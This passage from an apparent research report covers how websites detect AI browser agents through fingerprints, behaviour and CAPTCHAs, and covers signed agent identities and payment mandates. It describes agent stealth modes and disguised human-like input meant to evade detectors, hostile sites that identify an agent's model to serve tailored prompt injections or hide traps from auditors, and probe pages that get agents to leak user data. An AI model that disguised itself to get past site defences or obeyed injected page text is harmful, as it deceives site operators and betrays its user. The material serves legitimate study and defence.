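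Kang and colleagues' sample was also small. Their classifier made no mistakes on 30 people, but a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% would still be compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level. This calculation assumes that the 30 visits represent a website's real visitors, which they don't.

Both teams also trained and tested on visits from the same period, although agents change quickly. In the honeysite study, ChatGPT could be recognised perfectly by its JA4. When Kang and colleagues tested a newer ChatGPT agent later in 2026, its F1 score on connection data was only 0.46, because it resembled the agents from Anthropic and Google. The two teams tested different products, but a website that had written a rule for "ChatGPT" in February would have had the same trouble recognising the newer agent. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their classifier on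 later versions.

Local agent browsers often report a generic name, and other browser data may not help much to identify them either. HUMAN Security found that OpenAI's Atlas did not list Google's speech voices the way Chrome does, but warned that this was not a reliable signal on its own. In *Detecting Chrome vs Chromium-Based Browsers in Extensions (Comet, Atlas, etc)*, Tamar Y (2026) asked other developers for help after the User-Agent text and basic feature checks failed to distinguish Comet and Atlas from Chrome. To detect such browsers, a platform may need the kind of behavioural evidence Wang and colleagues collected.

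### Robots.txt, CAPTCHAs and proof-of-work

A platform that doesn't trust its fingerprints can give every visitor a test. Fayolle and colleagues put seven defences on separate honeysites and two combinations of defences on other honeysites. The table leaves out the agents' stealth modes.

| Defence | How it works | Scrapers stopped | Automation frameworks stopped | Agents stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
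| robots.txt | Lists pages that bots should not open | 1 of 3 | None | None |
| User-Agent filter | Refuses programs by name | 1 of 3 | None | None |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Rates the visitor in the background | All | None | Skyvern |
| Prosopo CAPTCHA | Can set a visible task | All | All | Crawl4AI, Browser Use, Skyvern, Claude with Opus 4.5 |
| Anubis | Sets the browser a calculation | All | None | None |
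| Cloudflare Turnstile | Checks the browser, usually in the background | All | All | ChatGPT Agent |
| Cloudflare Bot Fight Mode and Block AI Bots | Looks for suspicious traffic and known AI bots | None | None | Crawl4AI |

OpenClaw passed every defence, including both combinations, with either of the two models tested. Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5 also passed them all, as did the people. A combination of robots.txt, the User-Agent filter, Prosopo and Anubis stopped most tools, but ChatGPT Agent also got through.

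Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, and the only tool that stopped was a scraper that obeys the file by default. Anubis uses proof-of-work, making each visitor's computer do a small calculation that takes little computing power for one visit but a lot for millions. It is meant to discourage mass crawling and is poorly suited to stopping a single agent from buying one train ticket.

Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode let through even the simplest scrapers. According to the researchers' logs, it blocked only traffic from known data centres, and most of their tests ran from university addresses. The experiment also tested only Cloudflare's free tools, so it is weak evidence about the paid products a large rail company might use.

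The table gives one result per tool, not how often attempts succeeded, and "stopped" doesn't always mean the agent was incapable. Claude for Chrome refused to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA in 20 attempts, citing its safety rules, and the researchers counted each refusal as a block. A website that uses the CAPTCHA therefore relies partly on the AI provider's rules, which may change with the next model.

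Stealth modes often made agents easier to detect. Browser Use's normal cloud version passed reCAPTCHA and Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode, but its stealth mode failed both. In stealth mode, 98% of its IP addresses belonged to hosting companies or data centres, compared with 2% in normal mode. Crawl4AI's normal mode passed reCAPTCHA and Turnstile but failed Bot Fight Mode, while its stealth mode did the reverse. Its stealth mode also reported its notification permission as "default", which is not a standard permission state and which no other tool in the study reported.

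## Detecting agents from typing, scrolling and clicking

Even when Claude's extension and Anna share one browser, the rail company may be able to tell them apart by how each enters text in the form, scrolls the page and moves the mouse to a button. These traits make up a behavioural fingerprint.

### From events to features

A browser can notify a page's scripts whenever a visitor presses a key, moves the mouse, scrolls or pastes. A script that records behaviour stores each of these events with a timestamp and sends them to the server in batches. This invented record shows someone typing "an" and then clicking:

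```
   0 ms  keydown    a
  95 ms  keyup      a
 210 ms  keydown    n
 312 ms  keyup      n
1480 ms  mousemove  (412, 300)
1496 ms  mousemove  (431, 322)
1512 ms  mousemove  (447, 349)
1650 ms  mousedown  (447, 349)
1734 ms  mouseup    (447, 349)
```

The visitor held the two keys for 95 and 102 milliseconds (the hold times), with a gap of 115 milliseconds between releasing the first and pressing the second. The visitor held the mouse button down for 84 milliseconds. The three mouse positions form a slightly bent path, and a program can measure the angle of the bend. It can also group scroll events into bursts and record each burst's distance and duration, treating a burst with no measurable duration as a jump.

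A classifier needs the same set of numbers for every session. Wang and colleagues therefore summarised each session in 50 behavioural features, such as the median hold time, the range of mouse angles and whether the visitor pasted anything. If a feature could not be measured in a session, they entered −1.

### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues tested Atlas, ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern on a honeysite. Each agent completed 1,000 trials, divided among booking a flight, filling a shopping cart and replying to a forum thread. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, in 546 sessions. Besides the behavioural features, the researchers calculated 418 features from browser attributes. They trained classifiers on 80% of the sessions and tested them on the rest.

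They scored the classifiers by F1. For one class, such as Comet, precision *P* is the share of visits labelled "Comet" that really came from Comet, and recall *R* is the share of Comet's visits that received the label. Then

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*.

If a classifier labels 100 visits as Comet, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 80 Comet visits, *P* is 0.8, *R* is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62.

With people included, the average F1 across the eight classes was 0.82 for browser features, 0.999 for behavioural features and 1.000 for both together. The browser features did worst because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude often had identical attributes on the same test computer.

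The table gives the average typing times. The last column shows how long each visitor would take, at these averages, to type the 16 characters of anna@example.com.

| Visitor | How text enters the field | Gap between keys | Hold time | Time for the address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Keystrokes | 120.4 ms | 97.5 ms | 3.4 s |
| Manus | Keystrokes | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms | 0.87 s |
| Skyvern | Keystrokes for up to 20 characters | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms | 0.32 s |
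| Browser Use | Keystrokes | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms | 0.24 s |
| Claude | All at once, or keystrokes on request | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms | 0.02 s |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | – | 66.6 ms | – |
| Comet | Pastes, on Windows after Ctrl+A | – | 3.0 ms | – |
| Atlas | Pastes without pressing keys | – | – | – |

People also typed far less regularly. The standard deviation of the gaps between their keystrokes was 79 milliseconds, compared with less than one millisecond for every agent that typed. People often pressed the next key before releasing the last one. Manus and Skyvern pressed the delete key about as often as people did, so deletions were only a weak sign of a person. Manus used the key to clear a field before typing, while Skyvern repeatedly typed a text, deleted it and typed another with the same meaning.

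Some of these times depend on more than the agent. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds and a hold time of 1 millisecond, but the website measured about 5 and 10 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues suspect that the browser fell behind and then processed several events in a burst. If so, the same agent could have a different typing rhythm on a slower computer. A user's instructions can also change the fingerprint. When the researchers told every agent to type its reply in the forum task instead of pasting it, only Claude switched to keystrokes.

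The agents' mouse pointers jumped straight to each target, with a single movement event immediately before the click, while people's pointers followed a continuous path. Skyvern and Manus often scrolled to an element in one instant jump, which suggests they took its position from the page's code. Claude, Comet, Atlas and ChatGPT Agent scrolled in several short bursts, as an agent working from screenshots would. People usually scrolled for longer than the agents did, except for ChatGPT Agent, which scrolled farther and longer than people.

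Pasting was the most important feature in the classifier that used all the data. It may be less useful at a real checkout, where people paste discount codes and passwords.

The classifier was much less accurate on unfamiliar tasks when it used behaviour alone. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser features added, its F1 stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. Those higher scores probably overstate how well it would detect agents on customers' own computers, because the browser features partly identified the researchers' test machines, and no student happened to share a browser fingerprint with an agent.

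Behavioural evidence also takes time to accumulate. Using behaviour alone, the classifier took about three minutes to reach its best performance, and most agents had finished by then. Adding browser features cut this to about one minute.

### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also switched on the two controls against AI bots in Cloudflare's free plan. These fully blocked only Manus, while the other six agents completed their tasks. Cloudflare lists Manus as a verified bot, so it probably recognised Manus because the agent identifies itself. Cloudflare also blocked some requests from Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but these came from the companies' servers and were not part of the agents' tasks.

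FP-Agent recognised all seven, but the comparison favoured it because its classifier had trained on exactly these agents on the same website. Cloudflare's free controls mainly target crawlers and have to work on every customer's site. The test is also weak evidence about Cloudflare's current products, because the company began rolling out a behavioural detector to all customers on 13 July, according to its *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026).

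*Introducing Precursor*, by Elmore and Wolters, describes a script that Cloudflare inserts into pages as they pass through its network. The script records mouse movement, keyboard activity, changes of focus and whether the page is visible. Cloudflare's servers then check whether these signals are consistent, for example whether keyboard events occur only while a text field is active. The data accumulates over the whole session, so a bot can't start afresh by reloading the page. Elmore and Wolters argue that few bots can imitate a person consistently for that long, but they give no detection or false-alarm rates.

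### Traces of the automation software

Much of what distinguishes agents from people comes from the software that operates the browser. For *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright. They trained four detectors to separate people from conventional bots, without any examples of agents. Three misclassified 30%, 35% and 39% of the agent sessions as human. The fourth correctly identified all of them as automated, but the researchers consider this a coincidence that may not last.

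Choudhary and colleagues trained new detectors with agents as a third class, alongside humans and bots, and these detectors missed no agents. Including examples of agents in the training data probably mattered more than giving them their own class, although the researchers stress the third class. They acknowledge that a detector with two classes would also catch agents if its training data labelled them as bots.

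The researchers then disguised the agent's behaviour in 1,274 sessions, using curved mouse paths, human-like delays and, in 524 sessions, recordings of real people's mouse movements. The detectors still recognised every session, because Playwright did not produce the full stream of events that a physical mouse does. The rate of mouse events and the variation in how long the mouse button stayed down were enough to detect every agent. The features meant to capture pauses while a model reasons were unnecessary.

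The human data came entirely from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse, so the detectors might have been distinguishing between tasks rather than between humans and agents. Removing the typing and scrolling features made no difference to agent detection, which rules out the simplest version of that explanation. But people solving a CAPTCHA may move the mouse more than people reading a timetable, and the experiment could not rule out that this difference affected the results. It also did not cover agents that simulate a mouse through the operating system instead of through Playwright.

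In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) recorded 12 people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent on shopping tasks. The bots included conventional ones that used native mouse and keyboard input to pass for people. Xu and Li then tested four classifiers on a task and people absent from the training data. The classifiers recognised all 24 human visits and never labelled a bot or an agent as human. But only four people made those visits, which is far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

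All the errors were mix-ups between bots and agents. Two of the classifiers labelled 46 and 47 of 360 bot visits, respectively, as agent visits. The researchers had deliberately run some fixed scripts through Browser Use and Playwright's interface for agents. Xu and Li point out that a script that reproduces an agent's signals could pass as an agent without using a language model. A platform that recognises "Browser Use" has identified the software operating the browser, but not what chose the actions.

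### Identifying the language model

The choice of model also affects behaviour within one harness. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models in Midscene.js, a harness that works from screenshots. In four sets of tasks, the models answered questions using Wikipedia and chose products on Amazon. The researchers calculated 41 features from the agents' actions and their timing, without using IP addresses or browser attributes.

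The headline F1 of 96% is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The average over all 14 models was between 73% and 79% for both the questions and the products, compared with about 7% for guessing. This is still a strong result, but a website would often name the wrong model. It would also need to record many events, since the average F1 was only 27% after ten events and reached 72% after 100.

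The most informative features were the length and variability of a model's pauses. Adding random delays between actions therefore made the classifier much less accurate, but retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of the accuracy. The retrained classifier relied more on features such as click positions and the use of keys like Enter and Tab. Instructing the agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure also disguised them. In a test with four models, this lowered the F1 from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining raised it to 0.96.

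The method was weak on models that were not in its training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues left each model out of training in turn and tested whether the classifier could flag it as unknown. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, most results were above 0.6, and the best was 0.84 for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite scored below 0.5 on three of the four task sets, although it was easy to identify when it was included in training.

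The classifier distinguished six models with an F1 of about 0.8 when training and test sessions came from the same harness. When the researchers trained it on Midscene.js and tested it on Browser Use, or the reverse, it did about as well as guessing, with an F1 between 0.10 and 0.21 (guessing would give 0.17). Training on both harnesses raised the F1 to between 0.74 and 0.81. Classifiers also transferred poorly between websites, with an F1 of 0.26 to 0.30. A rail company that wanted to identify models would therefore need recordings from its own pages for each combination of model and harness.

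### Real customers and shared sessions

None of these experiments measured how often a detector would wrongly flag customers on a live website. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a 20% test set would contain about 109 human sessions. Even if the classifier misclassified none of them, its actual false-alarm rate could be nearly 3% (again at 95% confidence). Undergraduates are also hardly typical of a rail company's customers. The classifier had to assign every visitor to one of the seven agents or to the human class, so it could not flag an agent as unknown.

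People who use assistive technology would resemble agents on some of the most important features. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence without any keystrokes, and someone who navigates by keyboard may activate a button without moving a mouse. The studies report no results for these people, so a website that blocked visitors based on these features could exclude disabled customers without realising it. Phones also need separate tests, because a finger on a touchscreen leaves no mouse path between taps.

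A person and an agent can also share a session. Anna might choose the train herself and let the agent fill in the checkout form. Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that behaviour often shifts from human to agent and back. Their data covers 73,438 Cloudflare zones (roughly, websites) over 24 hours. They give no figure for how often these shifts happen, and the finding depends on Precursor's own classification of who was acting.

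Averages over a whole session can be misleading in such cases. If Anna and Claude each typed half of the characters, the mean hold time would be about 49 milliseconds, close to Manus's 53. The hold times would vary too widely for Manus, but a classifier trained only on unmixed sessions would have no examples of mixed typing to learn from.

The rail company would have to work out who ticked the insurance box from a single click. This may be possible, since the agents' pointers jumped to their targets, and Choudhary and colleagues found that an unmodified Playwright click lasts less than 2 milliseconds. However, none of the studies tested whether a detector could tell who made an individual click in a shared session.

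Behavioural fingerprints go out of date, as network fingerprints do. Two of the seven products in FP-Agent are off the market. The ChatGPT Agent that Wang and colleagues tested pasted its text, but the newer ChatGPT agent that Kang and colleagues studied typed it character by character.

### Recognised but not necessarily authorised

Even if the rail company establishes that Comet ticked the insurance box, it hasn't seen the instruction Comet was given. Anna may have asked for insurance, Comet may have misunderstood her, or a thief may have signed in with her password and instructed Comet. The keystrokes and clicks could be the same in all three cases.

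Blocking every recognised agent would therefore stop purchases that customers wanted. It would be more useful for the company to check with the customer when it recognises an agent, for example by emailing Anna before adding an optional charge. A confirmation button on the page would be less useful because the agent could click it. The company could also note "probably an agent" in the order record, which would give Anna a reason to check her agent's log if she later disputed the insurance.

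### Recording every visitor

Detecting agents this way requires recording people too, because no one can tell in advance which visitors are agents. The data can be personal even if the script never stores what someone types. Wang and colleagues took their definitions of gaps and hold times from TypeNet, a system that uses typing as a biometric, and their mouse features from research on verifying users' identities, so features that distinguish people from software can also help distinguish one person from another. The researchers hashed participants' IP addresses, switched off scripts that collected identifying data and obtained consent.

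According to Elmore and Wolters, Precursor records the rhythm of typing but not which keys a visitor presses. *Cloudflare launches Precursor to spot bots in sessions* (Lagonsin, 2026) also lists clipboard activity among the signals. Elmore and Wolters say that Cloudflare does not link the data to user accounts or persistent profiles, or show it to its customers. Visitors have little way to verify this. CyberInsider expects privacy advocates to examine the product closely.

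The risk is greater for a company that can observe visitors on many websites, and Cloudflare says it can observe more than 20% of the web. *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web* (2023) analysed the browsing of 2,148 people in Germany and found that their most-visited websites were enough to re-identify most of them in data from another period. Kang and colleagues cite a study of over 150,000 users who lost 78–85% of their anonymity within the first 60 seconds of a new session. Both findings concern browsing habits rather than typing rhythm, but they would apply to a behavioural detector if its operator linked sessions across websites, which Cloudflare says it does not do.

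Collecting less data would reduce the risk. Choudhary and colleagues recognised every agent from two features, so a script could calculate those two values in the browser and discard the individual events. But the values would be easier to forge than a full record, and the website would have nothing to check them against.

### Websites that attack agents

A hostile website can use the same methods to choose an attack. Lugoloobi and colleagues describe a site that identifies the model behind an agent, then shows it a prompt injection (text on the page intended to override the user's instructions) known to work on that model. The site could also serve confusing pages that make an expensive model use as much computing time as possible. The agent gets no direct signal that the site is identifying it. The researchers tested the identification but did not carry out these attacks.

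The preparation is affordable. Collecting all the sessions for the experiment took about three days and cost $2,890 for the models that the researchers accessed through paid services. Retraining the classifier took about three seconds. The attacker would need recordings for each harness, but can get them by subscribing to the same consumer agents.

A site can also learn about an agent's user from the agent's choices. *AgentTell* (2026) uses probe pages that prompt an agent to select the option that applies to its user. One page offers different reward schemes depending on how long someone has been a member. If the agent picks a scheme based on what it knows about the user, its click reveals that information to the site, even though the agent never typed it into a form.

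Such attacks could also mislead auditors. Lugoloobi and colleagues warn that a page might show its trap to one model and a harmless version to everyone else. An auditor who wants to know what Anna's agent encountered would therefore have to visit with the same model, preferably in the same harness, and might still get a different page.

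## Signed identities and payment authorisations

A website that relies on fingerprints has to infer that a visitor is an agent. An agent could instead declare itself with a signed identity, a cryptographic signature on its web requests that shows which operator sent them. Google and the card networks have designed further signatures to link a payment to the principal's approval. These schemes depend on agents and websites choosing to take part, and in 2026 many agents did not.

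### Web Bot Auth

An agent's operator can digitally sign messages with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Web Bot Auth applies this method to web traffic. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the procedure, which builds on RFC 9421, an existing standard for signing web requests.

The operator first publishes its public key in a small file at a fixed address on its own domain. For each request, the agent then puts together a short text that names the website, the operator's address and the period for which the signature is valid. It signs this text and sends the signature along with the request. Anna's train order might look like this, with invented names and shortened keys:

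```
POST /checkout HTTP/1.1
Host: rail.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796306602;expires=1796306902;
                 keyid="NFcW...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:gHzp...:

insurance=on&newsletter=on&email=anna@example.com
```

The brackets after `Signature-Input` list the parts of the request that the signature covers: the website's domain (`@authority`) and the operator's address. The rail company fetches the key file from agent.example, or uses a stored copy, and picks the key named by `keyid`. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks that the signature matches and has not expired. In this example, the signature expires after five minutes.

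The signature check has three possible results: valid, invalid or undecided. A result is undecided when, for instance, the company cannot reach the key file. Meunier and Major recommend that websites keep undecided cases separate, since an operator's server can fail whether or not the operator is honest.

The signature in the example doesn't cover the form. It would still be valid if someone changed `insurance=on` to `insurance=off`, or copied it onto a different request to the same website before it expired. Operators can also sign the page address and a hash of the form. The hash is optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, and requiring one would slow down the agents that do send data. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, which is a long time for a signature to remain reusable.

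### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at agent.example signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Anyone can register a domain and publish a key there. The rail company can recognise the same operator when it returns, but still has to decide whether to trust it. A signature also doesn't prove that a language model was involved because, as Xu and Li point out, a simple script can use an authenticated agent identity.

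The signature also doesn't identify Anna. The draft warns that a key belonging to one person could be used to track them, and suggests keys that represent a company or a type of agent. All the provider's customers would then appear under the same address. The rail company would know from the login whose account the agent was using, but not whether Anna had asked for insurance.

Signatures could still make a platform's records more trustworthy. The rail company can write anything into its own database, but it can't produce the operator's signature without the private key. If the signature covers a hash of the form, an auditor can confirm that the operator's agent sent `insurance=on` without taking the company's word for it. The company would have to store the full request, along with the public key, since operators remove old keys from their files. Clicks that send no request would leave no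 signature, and the signed form would look the same whether the agent ticked the insurance box or left a pre-ticked one alone.

A stolen key can still work after the operator deletes it from the key file. The operator has no way to notify websites, which keep accepting the key until they refresh their stored copies of the file. In the draft's sample file, that takes up to a day.

### Status and adoption

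Web Bot Auth is still a draft, which an IETF working group has adopted and intends to make a formal standard. The current version, dated 1 September 2026, expires on 5 March 2027 unless the group replaces it. Cloudflare already runs a programme for signed agents, and Akamai, another company that carries and protects web traffic, supports the protocol.

Agent providers have been slower to adopt signing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six products explicitly used both browser names like Chrome's and home or local internet addresses, and 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

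OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT Agent. Brent Maynard of Akamai says its newer agent, Dots, signs requests from the cloud but not when it works on the customer's own computer. He also says that Muse and an agent called Instinct do not sign their requests. The share of traffic that is signed could be quite different from the share of products that sign. Muse made 59% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security counted in October, so if Maynard is right about Muse, most of those requests were unsigned.

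### Stolen names and missing names

Without signatures, an attacker can impersonate an agent by copying a line of text. In one case, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from attackers using a popular agent's name. Help Net Security reports that every visit went to the sign-in page and returned errors, a pattern that no real shopping agent would produce. If the marketplace had exempted that agent from its defences, it would have exempted the attackers too.

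If the genuine agent had signed all its requests, the marketplace could have rejected every unsigned visit that used its name. But the attackers could then have posed as ordinary Chrome users, so signing protects an agent's name, and any privileges that come with it, more than it protects the website.

The telecom carrier described at the beginning had the opposite problem, a real agent that looked like a desktop browser. The traffic began the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, and grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to tens of thousands. A browser update revealed that it was an agent. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while the share of this traffic using it rose from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours, which suggests that one operator had updated a whole fleet of cloud browsers.

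The carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring. Its security vendor, Cequence, had rated more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious. This is the vendor's own account of its success. The method works only for fleets that update together, so it would not detect an agent in Anna's own browser.

Websites cannot treat a missing signature as suspicious, because most people's browsers don't sign requests either. Meunier and Major say that an unsigned request reveals nothing about its sender. The incentives also favour not signing. Maynard quotes OpenAI advising customers to have their agent try from their own computer if a website blocks it in the cloud. A website that blocks the signed agent may therefore get the same agent back without a signature.

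### Visa and Mastercard

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same signing standard for purchases. According to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the agent signs its request and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key. Further signatures cover the customer's identity and the payment. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* describes what the agent sends:

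- its intent, meaning whether it wants product details or a purchase
- data that shows whether the customer already has an account with the shop
- optional payment information

The shop also checks the agent against Visa's registry of approved agents. Web Bot Auth has no such approval step, so a shop that trusts Visa learns more from this signature than from a key on an unknown domain.

The evidence of what the customer wanted is weaker. An unofficial page by the Legal Context Protocol project reports that the agent signs the customer data and the payment data with the same private key it uses to sign the request. If that is correct, Anna herself signs nothing. In a dispute, the rail company could show that an approved agent announced a purchase and supplied her payment details, but none of the three kinds of information includes her limit of 80 euros.

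Computer Weekly's *What it takes to secure agentic commerce* quotes Reuben Koh of Akamai, a Visa partner, who compares Visa to a passport provider and Akamai to an immigration officer. Koh gives the example of an approved agent that declares it will browse but then starts testing card numbers. Akamai would have to detect this from the agent's behaviour, because the signature would still be valid. Koh leaves it to the agent provider to make sure the agent buys what the customer asked for.

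Mastercard's Agent Pay programme gives registered agents a substitute for the card number that works only for permitted uses. A separate framework, Verifiable Intent, is meant to record what the customer authorised. The unofficial site agentpaymentsprotocol.eu (2026) reports that Mastercard, Visa and others are developing common standards from Verifiable Intent and from Google's protocol, which has the most detailed public rules on who signs what.

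### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assumes that the shopping agent may be an attacker. It therefore requires a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, where the principal reads and approves the purchase. The approval produces two signed documents called mandates. The Checkout Mandate authorises the purchase of a particular basket, and the Payment Mandate authorises payment for it.

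AP2's *Flow Examples* give the steps when the customer is present. For Anna's ticket they would be as follows:

1. The agent fills the basket, and the rail company signs a checkout document that describes the order.
2. The trusted surface shows the order to Anna, who approves it, for example with a fingerprint. It then signs both mandates.
3. The provider of Anna's payment details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
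4. The rail company checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the basket, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
5. The rail company and the processor each sign a receipt.

A hash holds the documents together. The Payment Mandate contains a transaction number computed from the signed checkout:

*transaction number = SHA-256( signed checkout )*

If the rail company added insurance after Anna approved the checkout, the new checkout would have a different hash and no longer match her mandates. If the insurance was already in the basket, everything would match, but Anna would have had the chance to notice it on the screen.

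The agent can also buy without her. In this mode, Anna approves a set of limits in advance, and the agent later signs the final mandates with its own key. The shop and the payment companies check them against her limits. AP2's *Payment Mandate* has a format for the price limit, in which "under 80 euros" would be:

```
{ "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 7999 }
```

The rules define amounts in cents, but one of their examples gives the maximum as 100.50. A verifier that followed this example and read amounts as euros would accept a purchase of up to 7,999 euros. Developers will presumably notice such a mistake in testing, but it shows that the spending limit depends on details Anna never sees.

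The agent's total of 75.50 euros is within Anna's limit, so the insurance passes. To exclude it, she would need to limit the items as well as the price, which AP2's *Checkout Mandate* allows. The rail company would then have to reject a basket with insurance, although it profits from selling insurance. The payment companies couldn't catch the insurance, because the Payment Mandate contains the amount and the payee but no list of items. If the rail company is unsure whether a basket fits Anna's limits, it can return an error that brings her back to approve the order herself.

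The agent also drafts the limits. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the principal wants, so a misunderstanding can end up in the mandate, and Anna has to spot it on the approval screen. To keep the agent from buying two tickets, another rule forbids it to use a second set of advance approvals before a shop has rejected the first. Unless a payment company keeps track of earlier purchases, this rule depends on the agent obeying it, and the agent is the only participant that AP2 treats as a potential attacker.

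### Evidence in a dispute

If Anna later disputes the insurance, these documents could serve as evidence:

| Document | Signed by | Who may be able to supply it | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout Mandate, including the checkout | Rail company signs the checkout; Anna's or the provider's key, or the agent's key under advance limits, signs the mandate | Agent, rail company | The order and its approval |
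| Payment Mandate | Anna's or the provider's key, or the agent's key under advance limits | Agent, provider of the payment details, card network, payment processor | Payee, amount, payment method and hash of the checkout |
| Checkout receipt | Rail company | Agent, rail company | Whether it accepted the order |
| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Agent, provider of the payment details, card network, payment processor | Whether it accepted the payment |

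An investigator would recompute the hash of the checkout, compare it with the transaction number in the Payment Mandate, and check that both receipts refer to the right mandates. According to AP2, the result can be used as evidence of what the user saw. That is true if Anna approved the final order herself, but if she approved limits in advance, she saw only those limits.

AP2 allows the agent provider to sign the mandate in place of the user. If the provider signs for Anna, the mandate proves that the provider vouched for her approval, which doesn't help much if her dispute is with the provider.

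Another weakness is that different parties may hold the basket and the payment record. Anna's bank might have the Payment Mandate, with 75.50 euros and a hash, but nobody can work out the items from a hash. The bank would need to get the checkout from the rail company or the agent. AP2 acknowledges that an automatic way to request it would be valuable, but its rules don't cover this or how long anyone must keep the documents.

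AP2 would give the bank information that an ordinary card payment lacks. In a description of an earlier version, PayPal explains that card issuers learn from the Payment Mandate that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present. A bank could use this to apply different rules to disputes over purchases that nobody watched.

### Steps without a payment record

AP2 works only if the shop and the payment companies support it. An agent produces no mandates when it enters a card number in an ordinary web form, as Muse can do with a single-use card. The table compares what each method would record about the train purchase.

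| Step | Web Bot Auth | AP2 | Ordinary card payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all cookies | A signature on any request that the click sends | Nothing | Nothing |
| Adds insurance | The choice, if the agent signs a hash of the form | The item, if the rail company lists it in the checkout | Only part of the total |
| Joins the mailing list | The choice, if the agent signs a hash of the form | Nothing, unless the rail company includes it in the checkout | Nothing |
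| Pays 75.50 euros | The request, but not that the payment succeeded | Amount, payee and a link to the order | Merchant, amount and time |

The cookies and the mailing list cost nothing, so no payment scheme has a reason to record them. The same applies when an agent posts a comment, changes an address or cancels a booking free of charge. Cequence found that only 0.2% of agent visits normally ended in a purchase, so even universal use of AP2 would leave almost all visits without a mandate.

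### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon went to court to try to force an agent to identify itself. Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon had told the company that its AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it sued in November 2025. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, writes that the core of the dispute was Perplexity's decision not to send a User-Agent string announcing that the user had activated an agent, which would have allowed Amazon to block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first recognised and blocked Comet's agent.

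Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US federal law against hacking. In March, a district court barred Comet's agent from the store while the case continued. As JOLT Digest explains, the court distinguished the customer's consent from Amazon's and held that Perplexity had lost its right of access when Amazon withdrew permission.

On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon, using the agent as a tool, because Comet runs on the user's computer. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the browser and return instructions, but never contact Amazon directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for using such an agent. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved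 a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit went back to the district court.

Smith limits the decision to the meaning of "access" on the facts presented, so it does not establish a general right to use any agent on any website. He leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent on other grounds. The decision may offer less protection to cloud agents. When Muse visits a shop, a machine run by Meta contacts the shop's servers, whereas Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's. The judges also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

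### Amazon's exclusion of Muse

Amazon used those terms against Muse. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Meta launched the agent on 8 September and that Amazon blocked it on 20 September, after asking Meta to remove Amazon from it entirely. Amazon told customers that continued access by an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to, according to the notice quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that those conditions require agents to include identifying text in their requests.

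Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and that a second agent, Sentinel, approves whatever Muse sends online. These assurances address Amazon's complaint about credentials but not its complaint about identification.

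The block also shows that Amazon could recognise Muse without a signature, at least well enough to stop it and warn shoppers. A small rail company might not be able to. Because the conditions bind customers, Anna could breach them because of a header that Meta chose and she cannot change.

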